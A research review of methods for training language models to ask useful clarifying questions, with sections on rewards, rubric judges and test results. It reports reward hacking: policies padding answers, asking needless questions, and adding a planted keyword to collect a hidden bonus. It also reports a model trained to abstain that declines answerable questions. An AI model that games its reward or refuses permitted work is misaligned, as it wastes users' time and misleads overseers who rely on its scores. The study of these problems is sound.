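The penalty for asking a question averaged 7.3 points. Always asking raised accuracy by about 10 points on PACIFIC, which outweighed the penalty, but by only 2 on AmbigQA. The gain on AmbigQA was probably smaller because the small model often didn't know the answer even after the user had explained the question. If a model has only a 50% chance of answering either reading correctly, the value of settling a 60–40 ambiguity falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

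The trained model asked fewer questions as the penalty for asking rose, and it listed fewer answers and wrote less as the penalty per word rose. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. The untrained model did not, and on AmbigQA it asked more often as the penalty for asking rose.

Some of the improvement probably came from training the model to give better answers, not just to choose better between the three options. On AmbigQA's clear queries, accuracy rose from 35.6 for the model that always guessed to 41.3. Accuracy here is the F1 overlap with the correct answer, which a model can raise partly by matching the expected wording.

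The trained model asked a question on 40% of ambiguous AmbigQA queries but also on 26% of clear ones. Questions carried no penalty in about a third of the conversations, so the model had no reason to avoid them there, which makes the 26% less wasteful than it seems. The penalty also didn't depend on the length of the question, and the user's reply added nothing to it.

### Ambiguity depends on the model

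The rule gives a question no value if the model would give the same answer whatever the user replied. This makes ambiguity partly a matter of what the model knows, as Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?*

Their example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model has a reason to ask which film the user means only if it can give both answers. If it can give only the 2016 answer, asking won't help a user who means the 1967 film. Two readings with the same answer count as one, since the user would gain nothing by choosing between them.

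To find out which answers a model can give, Tang and colleagues ask it six times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer should fit, then answers the rewritten question ten times. The answer stays on the list if it comes back at least six times. The model should decline to answer if the final list is empty, answer if the list has one entry, and ask a clarifying question if it has more.

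On 100 carefully checked questions, this method recovered GPT-5.4-mini's possible answers with an F1 of 74, while the next best method scored 64. For the stronger GPT-5.5, an existing method scored 78 and this one scored 69.

A list of possible answers isn't enough to decide whether to ask, because it doesn't show how likely each one is. Tang and colleagues' rule calls for a question even if 99% of users mean the same film and a guess would nearly always be right. The rule can also miss a useful question. If a model has learned that there was a 1967 film but not who was in it, asking could lead it to say it has no answer instead of giving the wrong name. If a model doesn't ask, "Scarlett Johansson, in the 2016 film" is a better reply than the name alone because it shows the user which film the answer refers to.

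The same researchers found that AmbigQA, which many of these studies use, marks some clear questions as ambiguous. One is "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", for which the annotators gave a different answer for each of several years. When earlier studies faulted a model for not asking a clarifying question, the model may therefore sometimes have been right to answer.

### What a question costs different users

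The penalty for asking a question depends on the user and their situation. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with 60–40 odds, and a correct answer is worth 1. Guessing the likelier meaning is then worth 0.6. For a user at a keyboard who barely minds questions, the penalty might be 0.05, so asking is worth 0.95. Guessing is better if the user is driving and the penalty is, say, 0.5, because asking is then worth only 0.5. A long spoken list may be worse than either.

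In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) compare response strategies by how much effort they take and how useful the final answer is, which depends on the user. If a user asks "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?", a chatbot can refuse, say yes, list everything that might matter, ask up to three questions, or ask a long series of them. A long series may reveal exactly what the user needs, but few users would answer every question.

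They used the number of words in the chatbot's reply as a rough measure of the burden on the user. By that measure, GPT-4's short sets of questions imposed the lowest burden of the strategies they compared. However, the measure is the same for every user and covers only the effort of reading. "What are you wearing and what is the dress code?" takes a few seconds to read, but the user may have to describe a whole outfit and look for the invitation.

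REVOIR applies a separate length penalty to the user's reply. Each message has no penalty up to a word limit. The penalty then rises steadily until it equals the full reward for a right answer at twice the limit. In the main tests, the limits were 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. A developer could lower both for an impatient user, but would first have to find out how impatient the user is. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring the penalties from users' preferences or feedback, but leave this to later work.

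### Where the numbers can go wrong

The probabilities in the rule are the model's own estimates. If a model estimates that one reading is 95% likely when the true figure is 60%, it will guess and get 0.6, where asking would have given 0.9. The opposite mistake does less harm. A model that estimates 60% when the true figure is 95% will ask a needless question and get 0.9 instead of 0.95. But every needless question inconveniences the user, and most requests may be clear enough to answer without one.

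Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities for their version of the rule. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each task. In a set of guessing games with Gemini, it averaged 5.01 points against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty per question was 0.05. When the penalty was 0.2, it averaged −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With correct probabilities, the rule should do at least as well on average as asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would reveal. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for medical diagnoses than for guessing animals.

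Asking a clarifying question can make a model less accurate, even when asking carries no penalty. When Berant and colleagues made the untrained Gemma model ask a question before every answer, its accuracy on clear queries fell from 35.6 to 31.9 on AmbigQA and from 71.5 to 68.9 on PACIFIC. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set out the standard proof that such a question can't do harm, because the model can always ignore the reply, but the proof assumes that the model makes good use of the reply.

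Users may also be unable to answer. Someone with a broken laptop may not know which model it is. If the language model has to guess whenever the user can't answer, a question about a 60–40 ambiguity with a penalty of 0.1 for asking is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of users can answer it. Most of these experiments assume that nearly all can. Herlihy and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, along with the possibility that some users will leave.

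The value of a question also depends on how much a correct answer is worth. Dong and colleagues made a correct diagnosis worth 10 points and a correct animal worth 1, with the same penalty per question in both games. Their system kept asking about the illness for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it. In the example with readings at 95% and 5%, increasing the reward for a right answer from 1 to 10 raises the value of a question from 0.05 to 0.5, well above the 0.1 penalty for asking it.

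A wrong answer can also be worse than no answer. If a wrong answer scores −5 instead of 0, a guess that is 95% likely to be right is worth only 0.7 on average, and the model should ask. The researchers chose the stakes in these games, but a real user who asks about a medicine's dose rarely says whether the question is for a school essay or a sick child.

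## How can training reward useful questions and not needless ones?

Rewards that score a single reply don't capture the value of clarifying questions, and researchers have tried two ways to correct this. Some have a simulated user answer the question and then score the model's next reply. Others reward the question itself if it asks for missing information.

Both methods have produced models that ask more useful questions, but some of those models also ask too many. If training rewards questions and barely penalizes needless ones, a model can raise its reward by asking even when it doesn't need to. This is reward hacking, as padding is, and it wastes the user's time.

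### Scoring the answer that follows

Zhang and colleagues suspected that preference labels based on a single reply discourage questions, so they based theirs on two turns. For each query with several correct answers, they created one simulated user per answer. If the model answered at once, its score was the share of users who wanted that answer. If it asked a question, each user replied, the model answered each one separately, and its score was the share who got the answer they wanted.

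Suppose two users ask "Who was the president?" and one means Barack Obama and the other François Mitterrand. The reply "Barack Obama" scores 0.5. "Which country, and when?" scores 1 if the model then answers both users correctly. "Do you mean a head of state?" scores only 0.5, because both users would say yes and the model would still guess Obama for both.

When a question and an answer score equally, the label goes to the answer. A model that doesn't know who governed France therefore rightly gets no credit for asking.

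The labels are still biased towards asking. Each answer counts as one user, so a meaning that 5% of people intend has the same weight as one that 95% intend. Asking also carries no penalty apart from the tie-break. In the earlier example with readings at 95% and 5%, guessing was better than asking when the penalty for a question was 0.1, but these labels would favour the question.

Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on such labels with direct preference optimisation and tested them on AmbigQA. For comparison, they trained versions on labels from a reward model that had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table gives the F1 score of the final answers:

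| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-reply labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, two-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, two-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Two-turn labels beat single-reply labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. But the models in this comparison always ask a question, so the gain comes from better questions and not from better decisions about when to ask.

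The models in the last row do choose whether to ask, and they asked about 56–61% of the time. There is little evidence that they chose well. The Llama 2 version's choices matched the annotators' labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. A separate classifier trained to make this decision reached 59.0%, but using it led to slightly worse answers.

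Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model answered directly when the query was clear and its answer would have been right. It scored 61.9% on this measure, compared with 55.4% for random choices and 57.7% and 60.1% for two existing methods. In their summary, they report a 3% improvement over existing methods.

Surprisingly, asking also helped on clear queries. Llama 2's F1 on queries with only one answer was 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that questions can help a model find the right answer even when the query is unambiguous.

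The gain may also arise because the simulated user sees the correct answer when it writes its reply. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can rule out wrong answers without stating the right one. If a model asks whether the author was English or American, a simulated user who knows the answer can say "English", while a real user who wanted to find out who wrote the book might not know. To the extent that such hints explain the gain, the labels reward questions that draw out hints, and needless questions look useful. The model that answers after a question was also trained differently from the one that answers directly, which may account for some of the gain.

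The method stops after one question and one reply. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) reports that CollabLLM, a 2025 method by Wu and colleagues, scores a reply by its effects on simulated future turns.

### Paying for the right question

A developer who knows what information a request lacks can directly reward a model for asking about it. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) used a language model to remove details from ordinary exam questions and list what it had removed. A question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain became "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The list of removed details includes the patient's age, his medical history, how suddenly the pain began and what the ECG showed.

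The benchmark is called AskBench. In training, a judge model compares each of the policy's messages with the list and gives these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the final turn | −2.0 |
| Asks for nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks for some items on the list | +0.8 |
| Asks for every item on the list | +1.0 |
| Final turn: answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Final turn: answers wrongly | −1.0 |
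| Final turn: is still asking | −2.0 |

This reward subtracts 0.8 for a question like "Can you tell me more?" and adds 0.8 for one like "How old is the patient?", whereas a plain bonus for question marks would reward both.

Zhao and colleagues used these rewards in GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On incomplete questions, where the model had up to three turns, its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. It obtained all the missing details before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. Training helped more than prompting the untrained model to question the user first, as an expert would, which raised accuracy only to 49.1%.

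The table has no row for a request that was already complete. The training batches consisted of requests with details removed, so nothing in training encouraged the policy to answer at once. Zhao and colleagues then tested it on IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks. Before this training, the model answered all the clear tasks without asking anything. Afterward, it answered only 62.5% of them without asking. A second version, which they trained to correct false claims in the user's message, answered only 50% without asking.

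This is the over-asking one would expect from the reward, but the test set looks tiny. All the published rates on IN3 are consistent with a set of 8 clear tasks and 17 vague ones. If that is the set's size, the two drops amount to three tasks and four. Zhao and colleagues call the change a more conservative bias, which developers could adjust according to how much a question burdens the user.

The 400 test conversations in which the user makes false claims provide firmer evidence of needless questions. The version trained to correct those claims asked at least one unnecessary question after everything was settled in 46.3% of conversations, compared with 0.8% for the untrained model. The published formula for these rewards counts the items that the latest question asks about, even if the user has already supplied them, so asking again could earn the same reward as asking the first time.

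The penalty for answering early can also be unfair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the incomplete questions correctly but obtained all the missing details in only 12.4% of cases, so in at least 44% of cases it was right without all of them. Some of the removed details evidently didn't matter, or the model could guess them. Under the reward table, each of those correct answers would have earned −2.0 if it came before the final turn.

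One result suggests that the judge may have been too generous. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with nothing removed, the version trained to correct false claims scored 99.2%, up from 65.3% before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.3%. It would be surprising if a 7-billion-parameter model had learned that much medicine from practice at correcting users. The same judge model graded answers in training and in this test, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that this judge accepts. Zhao and colleagues checked the judge against two others on 50 conversations, and the verdicts on final answers agreed at least 96% of the time, but those conversations came from the incomplete questions, not MedQA.

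### Measuring what the user's reply adds

A list of missing details is expensive to make and sometimes wrong. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead measure how much the user's reply helps. Their method, CIGAsk, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and asks how probable the correct answer $y^*$ is under that copy, with and without the reply:

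$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_0(y^* \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \log P_0(y^* \mid \text{conversation without it})$$

For each question, the program limits the *counterfactual information gain* to between −0.5 and 2 and rewards the policy with 0.3 times the result.

In one example, a user looks at a table with figures for 2018 and 2019 and asks for the operating loss carryforward, a tax item. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeats the request, and the gain is about zero. If it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year. If this raises the probability of the correct figure from 45% to 90%, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69, and the reward for the question is about 0.21.

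The information gain can only reward questions that the policy asks. To teach the policy when to ask, Li and colleagues add a bonus that depends on whether annotators marked the query as ambiguous. On an ambiguous query, asking earns 0.3 and not asking loses 0.3. On a clear query, asking loses 0.3 and not asking earns nothing.

Because of that last zero, the bonus leans towards asking. Leaving aside the other rewards, a policy that isn't sure whether a query is ambiguous gets the most from the bonus by asking whenever the chance is above one in three. If answering a clear query directly also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one in two. (GRPO's division by the spread of each group's rewards may undo some of this difference.)

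Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial documents, with GPT-4o playing the user. They then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed:

| Reward | F1 of final answers | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, information gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
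| Without the information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

When training rewarded only the final answer, the model asked clarifying questions for fewer than one in ten ambiguous queries. This is probably because it asked none on the test set before reinforcement learning, so training had almost no questions to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by first training their models to imitate clarifying questions and then ranking several questions per query.

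Removing the bonus also made failed questions about twice as common. Sometimes the model asked a question and then answered it without waiting for the user, and sometimes it restated the user's query as a statement.

The model asks a clarifying question on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones, but only about 16% of the queries in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, then out of every 1,000 queries the model would ask on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be needless.

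The same recipe did much better with Gemma 2 9B, which asked clarifying questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones. By the same calculation, only about a sixth of its questions would be needless. Every figure comes from a single training run, so it's unclear how much of the difference between Qwen and Gemma is due to the models rather than luck.

When Li and colleagues used the policy in training, instead of the frozen copy, to compute the information gain for its own questions, F1 fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries. They explain that this score changes whenever the policy does, so it is no longer a steady measure of how useful a question was.

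### Questions that users can answer

Asking a user for missing information is useless if the user doesn't have it either. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with reports of software bugs, which often leave out details that a programmer needs. Checking whether the repaired program passes its tests is a fairly objective way to measure success.

The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite real bug reports to leave out certain kinds of information. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, fixed 43.8% of the bugs when given the full reports and 23.7% when given the incomplete ones. The researchers then estimated how strongly each kind of missing information was associated with the agent's failures. The association was strongest for error messages and other descriptions of what went wrong, followed by details of how to implement the fix, and then by descriptions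 of what the program should have done. This order is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

To find out which questions users can answer, researchers checked questions asked by GPT-5 and a smaller version of it against the original bug reports. They counted a question as answerable if it asked for a fact that was in the original report but missing from the shortened one. The answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see, such as the address shown in an error message. A question about the internal state of a program's cache is precise, but the person who reported the bug probably can't answer it. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer, but the answer tells the agent little.

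The team used both findings to train its 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, rewarding it for asking about information that affects success and for asking questions users can answer. It also rewarded the model for not repeating known facts and for covering different subjects. After a simulated user answered CLARITI's questions, the coding agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs. It fixed about as many with GPT-5's questions, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per bug, compared with CLARITI's 3.0.

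This is one of the few results in which training led a model to ask fewer questions than a strong model does, with no loss of performance. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success in this task often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew. They attribute this partly to irrelevant answers cluttering the agent's instructions.

A weakness of this definition of an answerable question is that it treats the original bug report as everything the user knows. A user may know which version of the software they run without having written it down, and the definition would count a good question about the version as unanswerable.

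### When declining to answer costs nothing

The risk in rewarding questions is easier to see in a related behaviour, declining to answer. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to say "I don't know" when a question can't be answered and to explain what is missing. One example is a mathematics problem where the solver must find $x^2 + y$ but $y$ is never defined. They don't class such questions as ambiguous, because the user's meaning is clear.

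For an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if its explanation matches a reference. For an answerable one, it earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Liang and colleagues tried three penalties for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question:

| | Correct, answerable questions | "I don't know", answerable questions | "I don't know", unanswerable questions | Declines and correctly explains, unanswerable questions |
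|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

With no penalty, the model declined more than a third of the questions it could have tried to answer. This setting also gave the best results on unanswerable questions, so a developer who tested only those would have chosen the worst setting for users who ask answerable ones.

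Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right if a question is answerable, and can always explain what is missing if it isn't. Without a penalty for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question, that response earns more reward on average than trying to answer if the chance that the question is unanswerable is above one-third. A penalty of 0.5 raises that threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 60%.

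By this calculation, the larger penalty should have made the model decline less often on both kinds of question. It declined slightly less often on answerable questions but more often on unanswerable ones. The model may have become better at telling the two apart, or the difference may be due to chance.

The table doesn't show that learning to decline also led the model to give many fewer correct answers, even with the full penalty. About 30% of the questions in reinforcement learning were unanswerable. When Liang and colleagues left these out of training, the model answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, about ten points more than the final version, and said "I don't know" to only 0.5% of them. But it also declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions.

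Declining is worse for the user than asking a clarifying question, which can still lead to an answer. Training should therefore penalize needless questions less than needless refusals. But if questions earn reward and needless ones carry no penalty, we should expect a similar drift toward asking too many.

### Knowing when to stop

Khebour and Krishnaswamy included a penalty for asking questions. They turned shopping conversations from SIMMC 2.1, a public dataset, into a game in which the user refers to an item and the model must work out which one. The model can name an item or ask about a property such as the brand, price or position on the shelf. It gains 1 point for naming the right item, loses 1 for naming the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question, with at most three questions allowed. A script supplies the user's replies, so they are always accurate.

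Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was first given the conversation and told only that it was a shopping assistant. It asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that needed none and in only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as whether the customer would like to add the item to the cart, and only a handful asked which item the customer meant. The 51.9% therefore reflects sales offers more than needless clarification.

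The program that sorted the replies counted anything ending in a question mark as a question, and it treated an offer that mentioned a price as a question about the price. A reward based on this method would encourage sales talk.

The researchers then trained the model in several ways. In supervised training, it imitated an *oracle*, a program that knows the right item and always asks about the property that best narrows the choice. Three reinforcement learning methods started from the result. One was GRPO. ArCHer, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the value of each turn. The researchers' own method, BACE, freezes the model that writes the questions and answers and trains only a small add-on that chooses between them. The last two columns give the share of episodes in which a method asked exactly as many questions as the oracle:

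| | Average reward | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.486 | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Imitation of the oracle | 0.938 | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 83.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. GRPO and ArCHer made the model slightly worse on average and much worse in the rare episodes that needed several questions. Partway through one of the five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions and answered after the first.

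GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, so a redundant question gets the same credit as a useful one, just as padding gets the same credit as a useful sentence. CIGAsk avoids this by rewarding each question separately, and BACE does so by making a separate choice at each turn.

The GRPO results also vary more than the table suggests. On the main test set, all five trained policies asked about every ambiguous reference, but the averages on a second set of 960 episodes imply that one of the five asked no questions. These results are hard to reconcile because they are supposed to come from the same policies.

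The near-perfect scores for when to ask are less impressive than they look, because the model sees a list of the items the user might mean. When the reference is clear, the list has only one item, so the model can learn to ask whenever there is more than one. 150 training episodes were enough for it to learn this almost perfectly. Over 99% of BACE's decisions follow that rule, applied to the items still possible after the user's replies. Outside the game, the model gets no such list and has to work out what the user might mean, which is most of the difficulty.

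Because the model learns to imitate the oracle's choices, it would ask just as often if the penalty for a question were 0.5 instead of 0.1. Berant and colleagues' model could adjust how often it asked because its prompt included the penalties.

### What would change with real users?

A language model or a script played the user in all these conversations, and the simulated user was usually cooperative. In AskBench, it reveals whatever the model asks for. In the CIGAsk experiments, GPT-4o played the user and was told to push back on vague questions, which is more realistic, but the user it played always knew exactly what they wanted.

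Li and colleagues tested a less reliable simulated user by replacing GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose replies matched the user's intention in only one of the eight cases they checked by hand. A policy trained with this user asked a question for 46.2% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% for the policy trained with GPT-4o. This drop makes sense because a question is less useful if the reply is likely to be wrong. It also suggests that a policy trained with an ideal user will ask real people too many questions, because they sometimes misread a question, ignore it or don't know the answer. Results with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, which passed all eight checks, were close to those with GPT-4o.

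Most of these rewards also need a short, known correct answer. CIGAsk could in principle score a question about a cover letter by how much the user's reply raises the probability of a reference version of the letter. But a long text contains many words unrelated to what the user wanted, and a reply might raise the probability simply by using similar vocabulary. The reward would then have some of the faults of an overlap score. A developer could instead use a reward model or an LLM judge to score the final letter, but that would bring back those graders' preferences for length and confidence. Software is more promising, because tests can check whether a program works regardless of how it is written.

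It is also uncertain how a policy's tendency to ask for clarification will carry over to a different mix of requests. On two sets of general questions outside its training data, the CIGAsk model asked for clarification on about 5.6% and 9.4% of queries. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that it doesn't ask too much. The second set comes from the same collection of Google queries as AmbigQA, whose annotators found more than half of the queries they examined ambiguous. The model may therefore have asked too little there, but this is hard to know because Tang and colleagues object to those annotations.

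A developer without known answers could still measure how many questions are needless. Before the model asks a question, a program can have it write the answer it would give immediately, hidden from the user, and then compare that with the answer it gives after the user replies. If the two are the same, the question counts as needless. This works better as a check than as a reward. If training rewarded a difference between the two answers, the model could raise its reward by writing a worse first answer.

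## Do combined rewards and rubrics close the loopholes?

A policy can exploit each of these rewards when it is used alone, so developers combine several, either by adding up separate scores or by having a judge mark each answer against a list of criteria. An answer that exploits one reward should then lose points on the others. Both methods help with some faults, but neither reliably prevents padding. In a 2026 experiment on medical questions, training on detailed criteria nearly tripled the length of a model's answers, and judge models that didn't see the criteria mostly preferred the answers from before training.

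### Adding up the scores

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

GRPO compares answers within a group, so a score affects the update only if it differs between those answers. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, correctness contributes nothing, even if the developer cares most about it and gives it the largest weight. The update then depends on the scores that do vary, and length nearly always varies. This is why a policy tends to improve the easiest score first. Some of its answers already do well on that score, so training can reinforce them from the first step.

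As with the length penalties, dividing by the group's spread lets a score with a tiny weight determine the whole update when the other scores don't vary. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *MO-GRPO*. For large groups and uncorrelated scores, the correlation between one score and the advantage equals that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If two scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on the update.

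They then trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, using as the reward the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score that favoured easy Japanese words. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while a Japanese translation from another method scored 0.40 and 0.69, so the English output had the higher total, 1.56 to 1.09. An LLM judge preferred the trained model's translations to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time.

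Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by dividing each score by its own spread before adding them, which raised the win rate to 68.8%. The same fix could backfire with a length bonus, though, because rescaling would enlarge a tiny bonus per word until it had as much influence as correctness.

### Correctness as a precondition

A combined reward for the earlier bridge question could give a reply 1 point for the right year, plus the share of the reference's words that the reply contains, plus 0.005 points per word. The reference is "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940."

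| Reply | Right year | Shared words | Length | Sum | Sum if correctness is a precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| The reference sentence | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| The reference sentence, padded to 120 words | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 120 words that repeat the question and give no year | 0 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 0 |

The padded echo in the last row scores higher than "1940" even though it gives no year. Doubling the weight on correctness would reverse that result, but it wouldn't help in a group where no reply has the right year. In such a group, the padded echo still scores 1.46, while "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1950" scores 0.89.

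Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that changing the weights often fails when one objective is much easier than another. They describe a stricter rule, in which the easier reward counts only if the harder one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$R = r_{\text{hard}} + g \cdot r_{\text{easy}}$$

Here $g$ is 1 if $r_{\text{hard}}$ is at least $t$, and 0 otherwise. They report that models trained this way did better on the most important objective than models trained with a larger weight on that objective.

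The last column of the table applies this rule to the bridge question. The padded echo now scores 0, and a group with only wrong replies has no effect on the update, as with GR3's multiplied penalty. The precondition stops padding from making up for a wrong answer, but padding a correct answer raises its score, so the padded correct answer still scores highest.

The rule also needs a reliable test of correctness. For open-ended advice, that test would have to be a minimum score from a judge, and any bad answer the judge scored above the minimum would earn the other rewards too. A clarifying question contains no answer, so it would fail the test unless the developer scored the conversation after the user's reply. A strict rule could therefore train the model to guess more often when a request is ambiguous.

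### A planted keyword

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests how quickly a policy finds an easy term in a weighted sum of rewards. The company published the study with an offer of free credits for similar experiments on its training service, and most of the results seem to come from single runs.

The policy was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which wrote short texts under rules that a program could check. One prompt asked for exactly five sentences on the benefits of exercise, in lower case and without commas, using "energy" at least twice. The reward was

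$$R = (1-h) \times \text{visible} + h \times \text{hidden}$$

where the visible score measured how well the text followed the rules, and the hidden score was 1 if the text contained a planted word such as "silver" and 0 otherwise. The prompt never asked for the planted word. Training lasted 100 steps.

In the first experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest with no other rules, and the company tried one planted word at a time:

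| Planted word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped. The starting percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once and "copper" twice, so they are rough for the rarest words. Still, the policy learned to use words it had almost never written, and it picked up the more common ones within 20 steps. Padding and caveats start out far more common than these words, so a policy would probably find a reward for them quickly.

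The second experiment kept the prompt the same and changed how the program scored the rules:

| Visible score | How it changed in training | Steps until half the texts had the planted word |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass all nine checks | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average of nine checks | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
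| Average of seven checks | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Prime Intellect concludes that a policy starts using the keyword soonest when it can't improve the visible score, either because the score is already perfect or because a better one is out of reach. That fits most of the table, but it doesn't explain why the policy started using the keyword sooner with nine checks than with seven, since the nine-check score had more room to improve. Even in the slowest run, half the texts contained the keyword before training ended.

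Requiring all nine checks led to the fastest hack, but that run didn't test a true precondition. The model still received the bonus for the keyword "silver" when its text failed the checks. A true precondition would have withheld the bonus from those texts.

Direct attempts to block the keyword backfired. One run added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The company reports that this encouraged the hack, because many ordinary words also contain a "v" and the visible score became harder to raise. In another run, the prompt included an instruction not to write about metals, and use of the keyword rose sharply at step 41 instead of step 64. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the rise came at step 53 instead of step 66.

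An academic paper, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found much the same in an experiment with an LLM judge. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score for one planted feature at a time: particular words, a particular format, blessings, or praise of the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and on instruction following. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began exploiting a feature sooner if answers with that feature tended to be good early in training, as long answers often are.

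### Grading against a list of criteria

A rubric reward is another weighted sum. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. The criteria can be much more specific than "relevant" or "clear", which should make them harder to satisfy with empty text.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own criteria. The training grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same criteria, but training did not use its scores.

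With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score on medical questions kept rising almost to the end, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The researchers also tracked the criteria that the grader began to credit in each 25-step period. The share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

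Part of that rise may come from the measure itself. Once a policy stops improving, few new credits are genuine, so a weak grader's random mistakes make up a larger share of them. However, results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, also got worse late in training with the weak grader but not with the strong one.

The grader's mistaken credits fell into three groups of similar size. It accepted part of a requirement with several parts, inferred a statement the answer never made, or accepted something close to what the criterion asked for. In 21% of all cases, it checked only that the answer was on the right topic, the kind of mistake that would give credit to an echo.

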